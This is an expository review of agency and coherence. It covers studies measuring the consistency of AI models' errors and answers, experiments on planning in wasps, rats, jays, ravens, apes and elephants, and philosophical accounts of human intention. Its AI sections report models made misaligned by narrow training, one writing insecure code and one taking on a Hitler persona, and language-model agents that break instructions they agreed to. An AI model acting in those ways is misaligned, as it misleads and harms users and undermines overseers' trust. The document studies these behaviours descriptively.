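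In the coding tasks, automatic tests checked each program the model wrote. If a model fails a test in a share q of its attempts, its error on that test is q, its bias² is q² and its variance is q − q². Its error-incoherence is therefore (q − q²) / q = 1 − q:

| Attempts that fail | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
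| 10% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

A rise in error-incoherence alone does not show that a model has become more erratic. A model that goes from failing half the time to failing a tenth of the time becomes more consistent in the ordinary sense, yet its error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Over many tests, the figure also depends on how the failures are spread.

Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. The clearest result was that the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Part of the reason could be that longer tasks are harder, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their error-incoherence was substantially higher. The arithmetic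 in the table cannot easily explain this, because it links error-incoherence to the failure rate, which hardly changed.

The results for model size are mixed. In the Qwen3 family, error-incoherence fell with model size on easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest ones, though that rise was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers interpret this to mean that the networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

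Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as expected from statistics. But an agent acting in the world often cannot average its attempts, because it cannot undo an action and try again. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that this does not follow. A model with almost no error could have an error-incoherence near 1 and still be extremely effective, while a broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent. One of the "Hot Mess" researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. He maintained that the measure still helps in judging danger, because errors that differ from one attempt to the next do not amount to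 pursuing one wrong goal. That seems right for the errors, but it gives no reassurance about a harmful goal that training has rewarded, deliberately or accidentally, as the "Hot Mess" paper accepts.

### Contradictory answers and unstable preferences

Answers can also vary for reasons that have nothing to do with incoherence. A question may be ambiguous, or the model may have no preference between the options. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, tried to exclude both with 175 short, clear questions that either had high stakes or had an obviously desirable answer. They put each question to a model 20 times, and another model sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. Consistently refusing to answer counted as one position. They then calculated the entropy of the split:

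H = −Σ p × ln p

Here p is the share of answers that take each position. If all 20 answers agree, H is 0. If they split evenly between two positions, H is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged only 0.06. They took the same position every time on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model. Models that researchers had given bad habits through narrow extra training did much worse. One of them, trained to write insecure code, gave five incompatible accounts of itself when asked who it was. Another, known for adopting the persona of Adolf Hitler, was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when asked who it was. It had apparently learned to bring up Hitler in any context rather than to maintain a stable Hitler persona.

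Graham and colleagues dispute Hägele and colleagues' claims about size, reporting that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend on the same data. But the two studies mostly measure different things. A model can describe itself the same way every time and still make a different mistake on each attempt at a long coding task. Graham and colleagues designed their test to detect only glaring contradictions, so they do not claim that the best models are generally coherent.

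Evidence is also divided on whether larger models have more consistent preferences. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) cites work in which they did, and says that developers increasingly train for coherence directly. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) found no such link across 16 models. Its tests changed the options in steps and checked whether a model's preferences changed in the expected direction at every step. On average they did so in only 58.1% of cases, and some small models did about as well as much more capable ones. However, small models often learn from the outputs of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

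A thermostat would pass most tests of consistency, since it responds the same way to the same temperature every time. Coherence therefore seems to add to agency mainly when a system has other abilities to coordinate. A weighted total cannot express this, because it gives the thermostat the same credit for coherence as it gives an equally consistent person carrying out a ten-year plan.

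## Animals: habit, goal-directed action and planning for later

For decades, philosophers and cognitive scientists have used a story about a digger wasp, *Sphex*, to illustrate how animals can be as rigid as a thermostat, which responds the same way every time. The wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young and drags it to the entrance of her burrow. She leaves it there while she inspects the burrow, then comes out and pulls it in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the story, she repeats this forty times without ever taking the cricket straight inside.

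Dennett used the story for thirty years, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traced it to its origin and found that it misreports the observations. The French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published the experiment in 1879, described a wasp that repeated the inspection forty times. But he also tested another colony of the same species, whose wasps began dragging the cricket straight in after a few trials.

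Later observers had mixed results too. Around 1900, the American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested one wasp on three days. She stopped inspecting after four repetitions on two of the days and after seven on the other. In another species of digger wasp, the biologist Baerends saw up to twenty repetitions before a wasp changed her behaviour. Walter Teschner found the same maximum in that species, but no more than four repetitions in a closely related one. Jane Brockmann ran a more systematic test in 1985, moving the prey of 31 wasps up to fifteen times each. Twelve wasps repeated the inspection every time, ten took the prey in sooner, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons.

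The repeated visits may also be useful. Some of Teschner's wasps went inside to turn round, so that they could come out head first and grab the prey. In a different kind of inspection, a wasp with several nests checks how much food each larva has left and adjusts how much it brings for the rest of the day. Baerends showed this by changing the contents of artificial nests.

Digger wasps are less rigid than the story suggests, although 12 of 31 did get stuck. Moving the cricket is a poor test of whether a wasp has a goal, because a wasp that stops inspecting after four trials may be trying to get the cricket inside, or her response to the entrance may simply weaken with repetition. Changing how much the animal wants the result is a more informative way to tell a goal from a habit.

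### The devaluation test

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it expects the food and wants it. Or the sight of the lever may trigger the press because food followed pressing in the past, which would make it a habit. The rat behaves the same way in both cases as long as the food is good. Psychologists tell them apart with the devaluation test:

1. Train the rat to press a lever for food, such as sugar pellets.
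2. Give the rat free pellets, then inject it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. After a few such sessions it dislikes the pellets. Other rats get a harmless injection and go on liking them.
3. Let the rat press the lever again, but deliver no pellets, and count its presses.
4. Later, let the lever deliver pellets again to check that the rat really has stopped wanting them.

*Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* describes a typical version, with three days of injections and a ten-minute test.

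The experimenter withholds the pellets in step 3 because the rat could otherwise stop pressing the lever after tasting one or two, which would show only that it learns from unpleasant results. The rat has never pressed the lever and got a pellet it disliked, so to stop pressing without tasting one, it has to combine two things it learned separately, that the lever produces pellets and that pellets are now unpleasant.

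*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) reported that rats could pass a test of goal-directed action. The rats pressed a lever for one food and received another without working for it. They then learned, through illness, to dislike one of the two foods. Rats that had learned to dislike the lever food pressed less than rats that had learned to dislike the other food. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone could not explain the difference.

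A rat that passes the test presses the lever partly because of what the pellet is worth to it now. This matches one mark of a subgoal, that the system stops seeking a state when the state no longer helps. Passing does not show that the rat compares several possible actions, or that it looks far ahead, since the pellet normally arrives soon after the press.

### How practice turns an action into a habit

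Rats that pass the test may fail it after more practice. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* reports Adams's finding that moderately trained rats pressed a lever less once the food had lost its value, while overtrained rats kept pressing. With overtraining, the lever press had changed from a goal-directed action into a habit.

Overtraining does not always have this effect. Rescorla and Colwill (1985) reported the opposite in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had pressed a lever for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed it less right after free access to alcohol. With further training, some rats became more sensitive to this devaluation and others less.

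The reward schedule may explain part of the disagreement. In the alcohol experiment, each press had a fixed chance of producing a reward, so a rat that pressed faster got more rewards. When the reward depends mainly on how much time has passed, pressing faster gains the rat little, and habits tend to form more easily. Drugs also affect habit formation. Rats given amphetamine before training can act from habit after only a little practice, which suggests that habits and goal-directed actions depend on partly separate brain processes.

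Given these results, describing a species as goal-directed or habitual is misleading. A rat can be goal-directed about a lever in its first week of training but not in its tenth, or about one lever but not another. A comparison between a rat and a machine therefore has to specify the action and how much practice each has had.

### Storing food for the next morning

A rat that presses a lever for food is usually already hungry. Planning ahead can require acting on a need one doesn't feel yet, as when someone who has just eaten dinner buys food for breakfast. The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis holds that only humans can do this. Its supporters can explain a squirrel's winter store by instinct, so a convincing test must involve a future need that instinct has not prepared the animal for.

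Caroline Raby and colleagues devised such a test in 2007 for eight western scrub-jays, birds that hide food and retrieve it later. Yong (2008) describes the procedure in *Bird-brained jays can plan for the future*. Each jay lived in a cage with a middle section and a room at each end. In the evening it ate powdered pine nuts, which it could not store, and then went without food overnight. In the morning the researchers shut it in one end room for two hours. One room always contained breakfast and the other never did.

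After three mornings in each room, the jays unexpectedly received whole pine nuts in the evening and could store them in either room. According to *Time in mind*, a 2026 review, they stored on average about 16.3 items in the room without breakfast and 5.4 in the other. A difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The jays had not stored food in either room earlier in the experiment, so no earlier reward could have taught them which room to choose.

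The jays might still have favoured that room because they associated it with hunger. Raby and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which one room always provided peanuts for breakfast and the other always provided dog kibble. When the jays could store both foods, they put more of each in the room that usually lacked it.

A simpler explanation fits both experiments. Jays may have a tendency to store food wherever they have found little of it before, without any thought of the next morning. Spreading food around would protect it, since a thief that found one store would not get everything. Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021), in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays’ caching for the future*, designed an experiment in which this tendency and planning lead to different choices. On nine days, a jay visited rooms A, B and C in rotation, and found food every other day. A jay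 that found food on the first day had this experience:

| Room | Food on its three visits | Next visit if the pattern continues |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes, no, yes | Tomorrow, without food |
| B | No, yes, no | In two days, with food |
| C | Yes, no, yes | In three days, without food |

On the ninth day, the jay could store food in all three rooms. If it planned for the next day, it should have chosen room A, and if it planned for the next three days, it should have chosen rooms A and C. If it merely evened out the supply, it should have chosen room B, where it had found food only once.

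The six jays that completed this test mostly spread their food evenly. Amodio and colleagues calculated a 72% probability that the room made no difference, a 16% probability that the jays tended to even out supplies, and a 0.2% probability that they were planning. An earlier experiment with two kinds of food also favoured an even spread.

This does not refute Raby's result, because the birds were Eurasian jays, a different species, and each visit lasted only 15 minutes instead of two hours. The alternating pattern was also harder to learn than the fact that one room never had breakfast, so the jays may have been able to plan but not to work out what to plan for. Still, Raby's result came from only eight birds, and *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, a 2024 review, notes that Canada jays did not behave the same way.

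In other experiments, researchers fed jays so much of one food that they temporarily lost interest in it. The jays still stored that food if they would lack it later, which seems to contradict the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. But they had several chances to store and retrieve food, and Amodio and colleagues point out that the birds could have learned from the first retrieval which choice worked better. Raby's jays could not have learned this way because they stored food only once.

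### Apes and ravens that save tools

Great apes do not store food, so experimenters have tested whether they save tools. In *Apes save tools for future use* (2006), Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call report tests of bonobos and orangutans. According to Scientific American's *Apes Able to Think Ahead*, the researchers trained five apes of each species to use a tool to get a treat from an apparatus. They then blocked the apparatus, let each ape choose among suitable and unsuitable tools, and sent it to a waiting room for an hour. An ape that had taken a suitable tool and brought it back could then get the treat.

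The apes did this more often than would be expected by chance. An orangutan called Dokana succeeded in 15 of 16 trials. When the delay was 14 hours, including a night, she still succeeded more than half the time, and a bonobo called Kuno succeeded in 8 of 12 trials. Science News' *Mental Leap* reports that one orangutan brought back the wrong tool and then shaped it into one that worked.

Mulcahy and Call tested whether the apes carried the tool because they associated it with treats. They offered four other apes a treat for bringing it back even though there was no apparatus to use it on. Two never brought it and the others seldom did, which suggests that the apes in the main experiment saved the tool to use it. However, the four apes may have failed because they learned little from a treat that arrived long after they picked up the tool.

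*Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (Kabadayi and Osvath, 2017) describes a similar experiment with five ravens. Ravens store food, but in the wild they do not habitually use tools, and no one has seen them barter. The birds learned to open a box with a stone and to exchange a bottle cap for food with a person. Later, away from the box and the person, they chose between the useful object and three useless ones. In some trials the choices also included a small piece of food they could eat at once, but the stone or cap would later get them better food.

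| Delay before use | Small food on the tray | Chose the stone | Chose the bottle cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | No | 89% | 99% |
| 17 hours | No | 94% | 100% |
| 15 minutes | Yes | 74% | 73% |
| None | Yes | 100% | 100% |

The ravens found it easier to choose an object than to use it later. In trials with a 15-minute delay and no small food, they exchanged about 78% of the bottle caps they had taken.

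Kabadayi and Osvath emphasize the ravens' first trials, because a bird cannot have a habit of saving something it has never saved. Four birds faced each of the two kinds of object, and in these eight first trials they chose the right object every time and used it six times. The delay also affected the ravens' choices. Kabadayi and Osvath argue that if the ravens had simply liked the stone and the bottle cap, they should have chosen them over the small food equally often whether or not they had to wait.

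### A learning model that reproduces the results

Redshaw, Taylor and Suddendorf answered that the ravens might have chosen the objects because of what they had learned in training. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, tested this idea by simulating both the ape and the raven experiments. His model attaches values to situations and to actions, and changes each value after every experience:

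new value = old value + 0.2 × (value of what follows − old value)

Suppose that good food is worth 6 and everything else starts at 0. A simulated raven has a bottle cap, meets a person, gives the person the cap and gets food. After the first exchange, the value of meeting the person rises to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. After the second, the value of having the cap rises to 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24, because the cap leads to meeting the person, which already has some value. After 35 exchanges, the number the real ravens had in training, both values are close to 6, ignoring the small amounts that Lind subtracts for actions.

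Lind set the value of the small food at 2, so the simulated raven usually prefers the cap. Because the cap has become valuable in itself, the raven doesn't need to imagine meeting the person tomorrow. The cap gained most of its value in training, so a good first trial is not evidence against the model.

The model also reproduced several patterns in the results. Its simulated ravens did better than its simulated apes because, like the real ravens, they had more training and had learned that the other objects were useless. The simulated ravens did slightly worse when they had to wait and the small food reward was available. They chose almost perfectly when there was no delay, because every choice of the right object could then lead to food at once, which increased the object's value. A simpler version, in which only an immediate reward could strengthen an action, failed to reproduce the results.

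The simulated ravens chose the stone less often than the real ones did, and they gave up the bottle cap for the small food less often. Lind also had to guess how much the birds valued the two foods and what they knew beforehand. His simulations show that learning without planning could explain most of the results, but they don't show that it does. He concludes only that researchers cannot rule out this explanation, and says that his model does not yet cover birds that store food.

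Lind supports his case with AI programs that beat people at chess and Go using this kind of learning. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because AlphaZero combined learned values with a search through possible moves. Lind's model has no search, and he says it cannot simulate different outcomes.

Osvath and Kabadayi (2018) rejected the criticism in *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly*. They defined flexible planning as making decisions about a future the animal cannot currently perceive, in an area for which evolution has not prepared it. Lind replies that his model meets this definition. If planning instead means comparing the predicted results of several courses of action, the model does not plan, and the experiment does not show whether the ravens do.

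A devaluation test could help show why a raven chooses the stone. Suppose the raven saw in the evening that someone had removed the box for good, and then had to choose between the stone and the small piece of food. It would probably still take the stone if the stone had merely become valuable in itself, but it should take the food if it had wanted the stone for opening the box.

### Evidence from crows, rats and elephants

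*Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* ranks an experiment with New Caledonian crows among the strongest evidence that animals plan. Nicola Clayton, who worked on the jay experiments, and Thomas Suddendorf, a leading sceptic, helped to design it, and the researchers published their study plan in advance. The crows had to use what they had learned earlier to prepare for different possible tasks, so a general liking for one tool is a less likely explanation. The review says that the experiment, unlike the ape experiments, also had controls against simple associative explanations, but still calls the evidence for animal planning highly controversial.

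Some animals can complete several steps to reach one reward. According to *Why might animals remember?*, New Caledonian crows have solved three-step tasks in which they had to use one tool to get another, and great apes have solved tasks with up to five steps. Getting each tool looks like a subgoal. But an animal could also learn to value each tool through repeated experience of it leading to the next tool and eventually the reward, so success after long training is weaker evidence of planning than early success.

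Recordings from rats' brains suggest that the animals represent what lies ahead, much as the chess network contains information about future moves. Certain cells in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, are active when a rat is in a particular place. In one experiment, rats received a mild shock in one part of a track. When they later approached it, the cells for the places between them and the shock zone became active in order, and the rats turned away. In another, the cells for places along a path to a remembered goal became active in order before the rat set off, even when it had never taken that route, and the path predicted where it then went. Values learned from repeated journeys cannot easily explain a new route. However, the activity may accompany the rat's decision without causing it.

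People can also prepare for two outcomes when only one will happen. Researchers test this by dropping a treat into a tube that forks into two openings. In the original study, four-year-old children immediately put a hand under each opening, while two-year-olds and great apes covered only one. Later studies of apes and other primates have had mixed results.

Hope, Dittakul and colleagues (2025), in *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?*, gave the test to 12 elephants, which could cover both openings by making a scoop with their trunk. Most had about 180 solo attempts. Eight covered both openings at least once, alone or with a partner, but only one elephant, Nammei, did so regularly. She covered both in 89 of her 299 solo attempts, while no other elephant did so more than eight times.

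This is weak evidence that the other elephants could not foresee both outcomes. Covering one opening still got them food about half the time, and scooping with a trunk may be more awkward than holding out two hands. Nammei may have succeeded because she understood that the food could fall from either side, or she may have scooped by accident and repeated a movement that worked.

### Tomasello's four kinds of agent

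In *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), the psychologist Michael Tomasello arranges abilities like these in an evolutionary sequence. He uses living animals as models of extinct ancestors and argues that each kind of agent controlled its behaviour in a new way.

| Kind of agent | Model | What is new | Examples of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Lizards | Pursuing a goal flexibly, and holding back when acting would be a mistake | Lizards adjust how they hunt and can learn new ways to reach food |
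| Intentional | Squirrels and other mammals | Considering possible actions before choosing one | Rats pause where a maze divides and look down each path |
| Rational | Great apes | Understanding causes, and monitoring one's own decisions | Apes work out from a rattle which cup holds food, and look inside a tube before choosing if they did not see where the food went |
| Socially normative | Humans | Forming goals together and holding one another to shared standards | Young children try to bring back a partner who leaves a joint task, and object when someone breaks the rules of a game |

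Tomasello's sequence begins with organisms much more complex than a bacterium, which Barandiaran and colleagues accept as an agent. In his view, feedback between an organism and its surroundings is not enough for agency, and the organism must also be able to decide whether to act.

Some of the doubts about the planning experiments also apply to his evidence for the earlier steps. A rat that looks down both paths may be comparing what it expects to find, or may only be hesitating between two learned responses. Recordings of cells that trace a path in advance make comparison more plausible, but they come from a few well-studied situations. The evidence from apes is somewhat stronger, since an ape that checks a tube only when it did not see the food put in behaves as if it can tell when it doesn't know something.

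Crows and ravens do not fit easily into Tomasello's sequence. Kabadayi and Osvath note that the last common ancestor of ravens and mammals lived about 320 million years ago, long before the first apes. If ravens plan as well as apes do, the ability must have evolved separately in birds. The sequence could still be right for the ancestors of humans, but not every animal would have a place in it. A species could also have an ability from a later step without having all the earlier ones.

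The step from other animals to humans depends less on how far ahead an individual can plan than on working toward joint goals. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* observes that chimpanzees prepare sticks for catching termites and use them much later in another place. Like Tomasello, it links a further form of agency to members of the genus *Homo* who began to work toward joint goals. If two people agree to build a shelter, each can rely on the other to do a share of the work and complain if the other walks away.

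## Humans: plans, commitments and limits

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, the philosopher Michael Bratman argues that an intention about the future is a distinct state of mind, while a rival view treats it as only a combination of desires and beliefs. He gives two reasons why people form such intentions instead of deciding everything when the time comes. One is that thinking takes time, and people who decide early can act on careful thought even when they have no time to think. The other is that people have to coordinate with others and with their own later actions. Two people who agree to build a shelter, for example, can rely on each other only if both still intend to build it the next day.

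### Intentions as partial plans

In Bratman's account, an intention is usually part of a plan that leaves most details open. Once a person intends to do something, she stops weighing whether to do it. She still has to decide how before the time comes to act, and the intention rules out options that conflict with it.

Suppose Ana decides in January to run a marathon in October. She doesn't yet know how she will get to the starting line, and doesn't need to. But entries close at the end of February, so she has to register by then. In March she looks for an evening class. Tuesdays clash with her running group, so she considers only Wednesdays and Thursdays, and chooses between them on ordinary grounds such as cost. In May a friend invites her on a trip on the weekend of the race, and she declines without asking herself which she would enjoy more. In July she hears of a prettier marathon held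 a week after hers, but carries on as before. In August she breaks her foot, and her doctor tells her she can't run before December. On Bratman's account she now has to reconsider, because people can't rationally intend to do what they believe they cannot do.

Ana can want both to run the race and to go on the trip even though they conflict, but she can't rationally intend to do both.

### When to think again

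July is the hardest of these cases, since Ana might have chosen the prettier race if she had known about it in January. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report, which gives no reason to act once the view behind it proves wrong. Bratman replies that reconsidering has costs. Ana has arranged her training, her holidays and a hotel around the October date, and would have to think about all of them again. Reconsidering pays only if:

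gain from switching > cost of reconsidering

If the other race is worth 5 points more to her but she would lose 8 by working everything out again, she does better to keep her plan.

Ana can't do this calculation every time something changes, because doing it is already a way of reconsidering. Bratman thinks people mostly rely on habits that determine what makes them stop and think. If those habits serve her well in the long run, it is reasonable for her to keep a plan because of them. He makes an exception when switching is obviously better, even allowing for the downsides. She should then reconsider, unless she has a special reason to distrust her own judgment.

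Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle tests this exception. A billionaire will pay someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon that would make her ill but not kill her. A machine detects her intention, and the money arrives in the morning, before she has to drink. By the afternoon she has nothing to gain by drinking, so a rational person will refuse. But if she can foresee this at midnight, it is hard to see how she can form the intention. Edward McClennen argued that she should adopt a policy of carrying out such plans, and drink, because people with that policy get the money. Bratman disagrees because drinking is obviously pointless by the afternoon.

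Bratman suggests, though, that McClennen's policy might suit an artificial agent. Its designers can choose whichever strategy has the best results overall, while a person who reflects has to justify both the strategy and the particular act to herself. This contrast seems to depend on the machine not reflecting, since a machine that could examine its own strategy might also have to justify drinking the toxin when the afternoon came.

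### A program that keeps a plan

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned the theory into a design for a program with limited time to think. It stores beliefs, desires and the plans it has adopted, and works as follows:

1. One component looks for gaps in the current plans and proposes ways to fill them. Another proposes options when something in the environment changes.
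2. A filter discards any option that conflicts with the current plans.
3. An override, working alongside the filter, restores a discarded option if it meets certain conditions, such as offering an unusually large benefit.
4. The program weighs the remaining options and adds its choice to the plan.

An override that is too sensitive makes the program keep reopening its plans and saves no effort, while one that isn't sensitive enough makes it miss important changes. Cariani points out in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that, to be worth using, the override must also take less computation than weighing the options properly, so it will make mistakes. The 1988 design left the override's conditions open, and Cariani finds later proposals either too specific to one task or too demanding. He suggests reconsidering when a conflicting option is good enough in a single respect that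 the program can check with almost no computation.

A program can meet Bratman's conditions, since they describe what an intention does rather than what it consists of. But storing a plan isn't enough, since a calendar that stores Ana's race date will also accept a trip on the same day. A program intends something only if its stored plan restricts its later choices, and if it looks for missing means and gives up the plan for some reasons but not others. *Proactive AI* (2026) describes a conversational system that does part of this for a narrow purpose. It stores messages it may send later, along with occasions for reconsidering them.

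A promise to do something is weaker evidence. *Empty Commitments* (2026) cites work in which language-model agents agreed to instructions about how to proceed and then broke them. People do this too, so the test for both is how the stated plan affects later choices.

Young children only partly meet Bratman's conditions. A toddler who drags a chair to the counter to reach the biscuits has found a means to an end, but she probably has no plan for next week that limits what she will agree to today. She still steers events toward a goal, so agency in general can't require all of Bratman's conditions. He offers them as an account of planning agents like adult humans, and they explain well how such an agent can pursue a goal for months without thinking about it all the time.

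### Wanting to want something

Harry Frankfurt thought people were distinctive in their attitudes to their own desires. Lecture notes from Pomona College define the terms in his 1971 essay. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. Frankfurt calls the desire that actually moves someone to act that person's will. A second-order volition is a desire for a particular first-order desire to be one's will.

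A doctor might want to feel an addict's craving in order to understand his patients. He has a second-order desire, but no second-order volition, because he doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug. Frankfurt also compares three addicts, all of whom take it:

| Addict | The desire he wants to act on | Frankfurt's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Unwilling | The desire to abstain | A person whose will is not free |
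| Willing | The desire for the drug | A person who takes the drug freely, although his will is not free |
| Wanton | He doesn't care which desire wins | Not a person in Frankfurt's sense |

The willing addict acts freely because he wants his desire for the drug to move him. His will is still not free, since the addiction would move him even if he no longer wanted it to.

These distinctions are useful because people often speak loosely of losing control. Heyman (2017) complains that Volkow and Leshner, two prominent writers on addiction, describe addicts as losing their free will without giving a testable definition. Volkow tells of her grandfather, an alcoholic who kept drinking although he knew the harm it did. In Frankfurt's terms, he would be an unwilling addict only if he also wanted a different desire to determine what he did.

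Frankfurt counts young children and all non-human animals as wantons. The toddler with the chair is therefore not a person by his standard, though she is clearly an agent. One objection, from MIT lecture notes (2010), is that an adult without second-order volitions would still seem to be a person. Either way, second-order volitions are too strict a requirement for agency, and Frankfurt didn't propose them as one.

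Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* discusses a deeper objection from Gary Watson. Someone might be as indifferent to his second-order volitions as the wanton is to his first-order desires. Appealing to third-order volitions only moves the problem up a level, and Watson thought it arbitrary to stop the series by saying that the person has made a decisive commitment. Frankfurt later admitted that his notion of such a commitment was "terribly obscure".

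Suppose one thermostat controls a room's temperature and another adjusts the first one's setpoint to save fuel. The second regulates the first one's target, which resembles a volition about a desire, but nobody would conclude that the pair is a person. Frankfurt's account requires an attitude that is the person's own, and adding levels doesn't supply one.

### How far people look ahead

van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, measured how deeply people plan in a game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 4 by 9 squares, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 12 quadrillion unfinished positions, so nobody can search them all, but it is simple enough to model.

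Their model searches a tree of moves, as a chess program does, but it follows the most promising lines first, drops poor ones and sometimes overlooks a feature of the board. The researchers adjusted its settings to match each player's choices as closely as possible. They defined planning depth as the average length of the line of play that the model rated best, counting both players' moves. The model predicted 41% of the moves not used to fit it, well above chance. The squares it searched tended to be the ones that players looked at.

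The best-fitting depth was usually four to six moves, or two or three by each side. Thirty people played five sessions, and their depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session. Their ratings on the Elo scale, which is also used in chess, rose by 90 points, enough for an expected score of about 63% against a player at their original rating. The researchers attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. Changes in how players judged positions did not contribute to the gain and may have reduced it by about 7 points. Among 1,000 users of a mobile app, depth also rose by a little under one move over 100 games.

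The estimate of four to six moves is less certain than the increase with experience. It is higher than players' own accounts suggest and than some earlier studies found. Van Opheusden and colleagues say the model plans the first few moves concretely and later ones more loosely. It also often keeps searching after its choice is settled. When they made it stop sooner, the estimated depth fell, but the effect of experience remained. With 20 seconds per move instead of 5, people searched about 0.6 moves deeper but played no better, perhaps because they overlooked more.

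Ma, Phaneuf and colleagues, in *Distinct Developmental Trajectories In The Cognitive Components Of Complex Planning*, gave the same game to 156 people aged 8 to 25. Older players planned further ahead, but planning depth predicted playing strength only among those aged 18 or over. Among children aged 8 to 12, the best predictor was how well they judged positions, so a young player can improve a great deal without looking further ahead.

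Chess is harder to study this way because individual players' moves are hard to model. Researchers have relied on players' spoken reports and on experiments such as asking them to rebuild a position from memory. Some concluded that experts mainly recognise more patterns, others that they also search more deeply, and the question was still open in 2023. Both explanations can be true. In four-in-a-row, stronger players were better at reconstructing the features that matter for judging a position. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that this lets stronger players evaluate more positions in the same time and so plan further ahead.

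Wei Ji Ma, who worked on both four-in-a-row studies, said in a New York University news release (Medical Xpress, 2023) that researchers still have to connect planning in the laboratory with planning in real life. In the study of children and young adults, older participants reported thinking more about the future (a correlation with age of 0.37) and making slightly fewer impulsive choices (−0.18). But once the researchers allowed for age, neither answer was related to planning depth in the game, which suggests that the gap between laboratory and everyday planning may be wide.

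### Why people depart from their own plans

A person may prefer 100 dollars today to 110 tomorrow, yet prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30. A constant discount factor can't produce both choices, because the extra day reduces the larger sum by the same proportion each time. Psychologists often describe the pattern with a hyperbolic curve, in which a reward A after a delay of D days has the present value

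V = A / (1 + k × D)

Here k measures impatience. With a deliberately steep k of 0.2 per day, the values are:

| Choice | Value of 100 | Value of 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Today or tomorrow | 100 | 92 |
| In 30 or 31 days | 14.3 | 15.3 |

This person plans to wait for the 110 but changes her mind when the smaller reward is less than five days away, even though she has learned nothing new. Similarly, Ana may sincerely intend on Monday evening to run at six the next morning, but at six she may prefer to stay in bed.

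Bratman's theory gives Ana a reason to keep the plan she made on Monday evening. Staying in bed may seem obviously better at six, but she has reason to distrust that judgment because she knows from experience that she will regret staying in by nine. An intention that resists reconsideration protects her from acting on a preference that lasts ten minutes. It can't help if the plan itself was a mistake, and some people persist for years in careers they should have left.

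Other departures can occur when people are torn between two goals or act from habit, without any change in how they value time. Ngo, replying to readers of *AGI safety from first principles*, observed that people also tend to consider only plans they have seen others carry out. People pursue most goals within unstated limits. For example, someone who wants a coffee doesn't order ten to make sure that one arrives.

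People also abandon plans without deciding to. Ana might miss a week of marathon training with a cold, then another, and notice in September that she has stopped training. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, argues that Bratman's norm of stability needs a supplement for plans that people drop without reconsidering them. Abandoning a goal isn't always a failure. If Ana gives up the marathon because she finds she hates running, she is using the capacity to revise goals that makes human agency flexible.

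### How people keep going for decades

People compensate for these limits by changing their circumstances. Suppose that on a cold July morning Ana's bed is worth 10 to her, while the run is worth 100 in October, 90 days away. On the steep curve above, the run has a present value of 100 / (1 + 18), or about 5.3, so she stays in bed. Now suppose a friend is waiting on the corner, and letting him down would immediately reduce the value of staying in bed by 8, to 2. She now runs, even though she cares about October no more than before.

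Deadlines work in a similar way, while written plans spare people from having to remember the details or work them out again. When an employer pays part of each salary into a pension, employees don't have to decide each month whether to save. Bratman adds that people are more willing to help and make plans with someone they know keeps appointments, which creates social pressure to hold stable intentions. Similarly, a writer who trusts herself not to drop a book at the first difficulty has more reason to make sacrifices for it now.

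One could therefore say that the long-range agent is Ana together with her diary, her friend and her running group, rather than Ana alone. It helps to look at what happens when a part fails. If the group breaks up and Ana finds another, she is the one holding the goal, and the group was a means. If Ana leaves and the group recruits someone else to keep its relay team going, the group is pursuing a goal of its own. In a marriage or a small firm, the members and the group may each repair the other, and then both descriptions are reasonable. Chai and Railton allow that an organised group of agents can itself be an agent.

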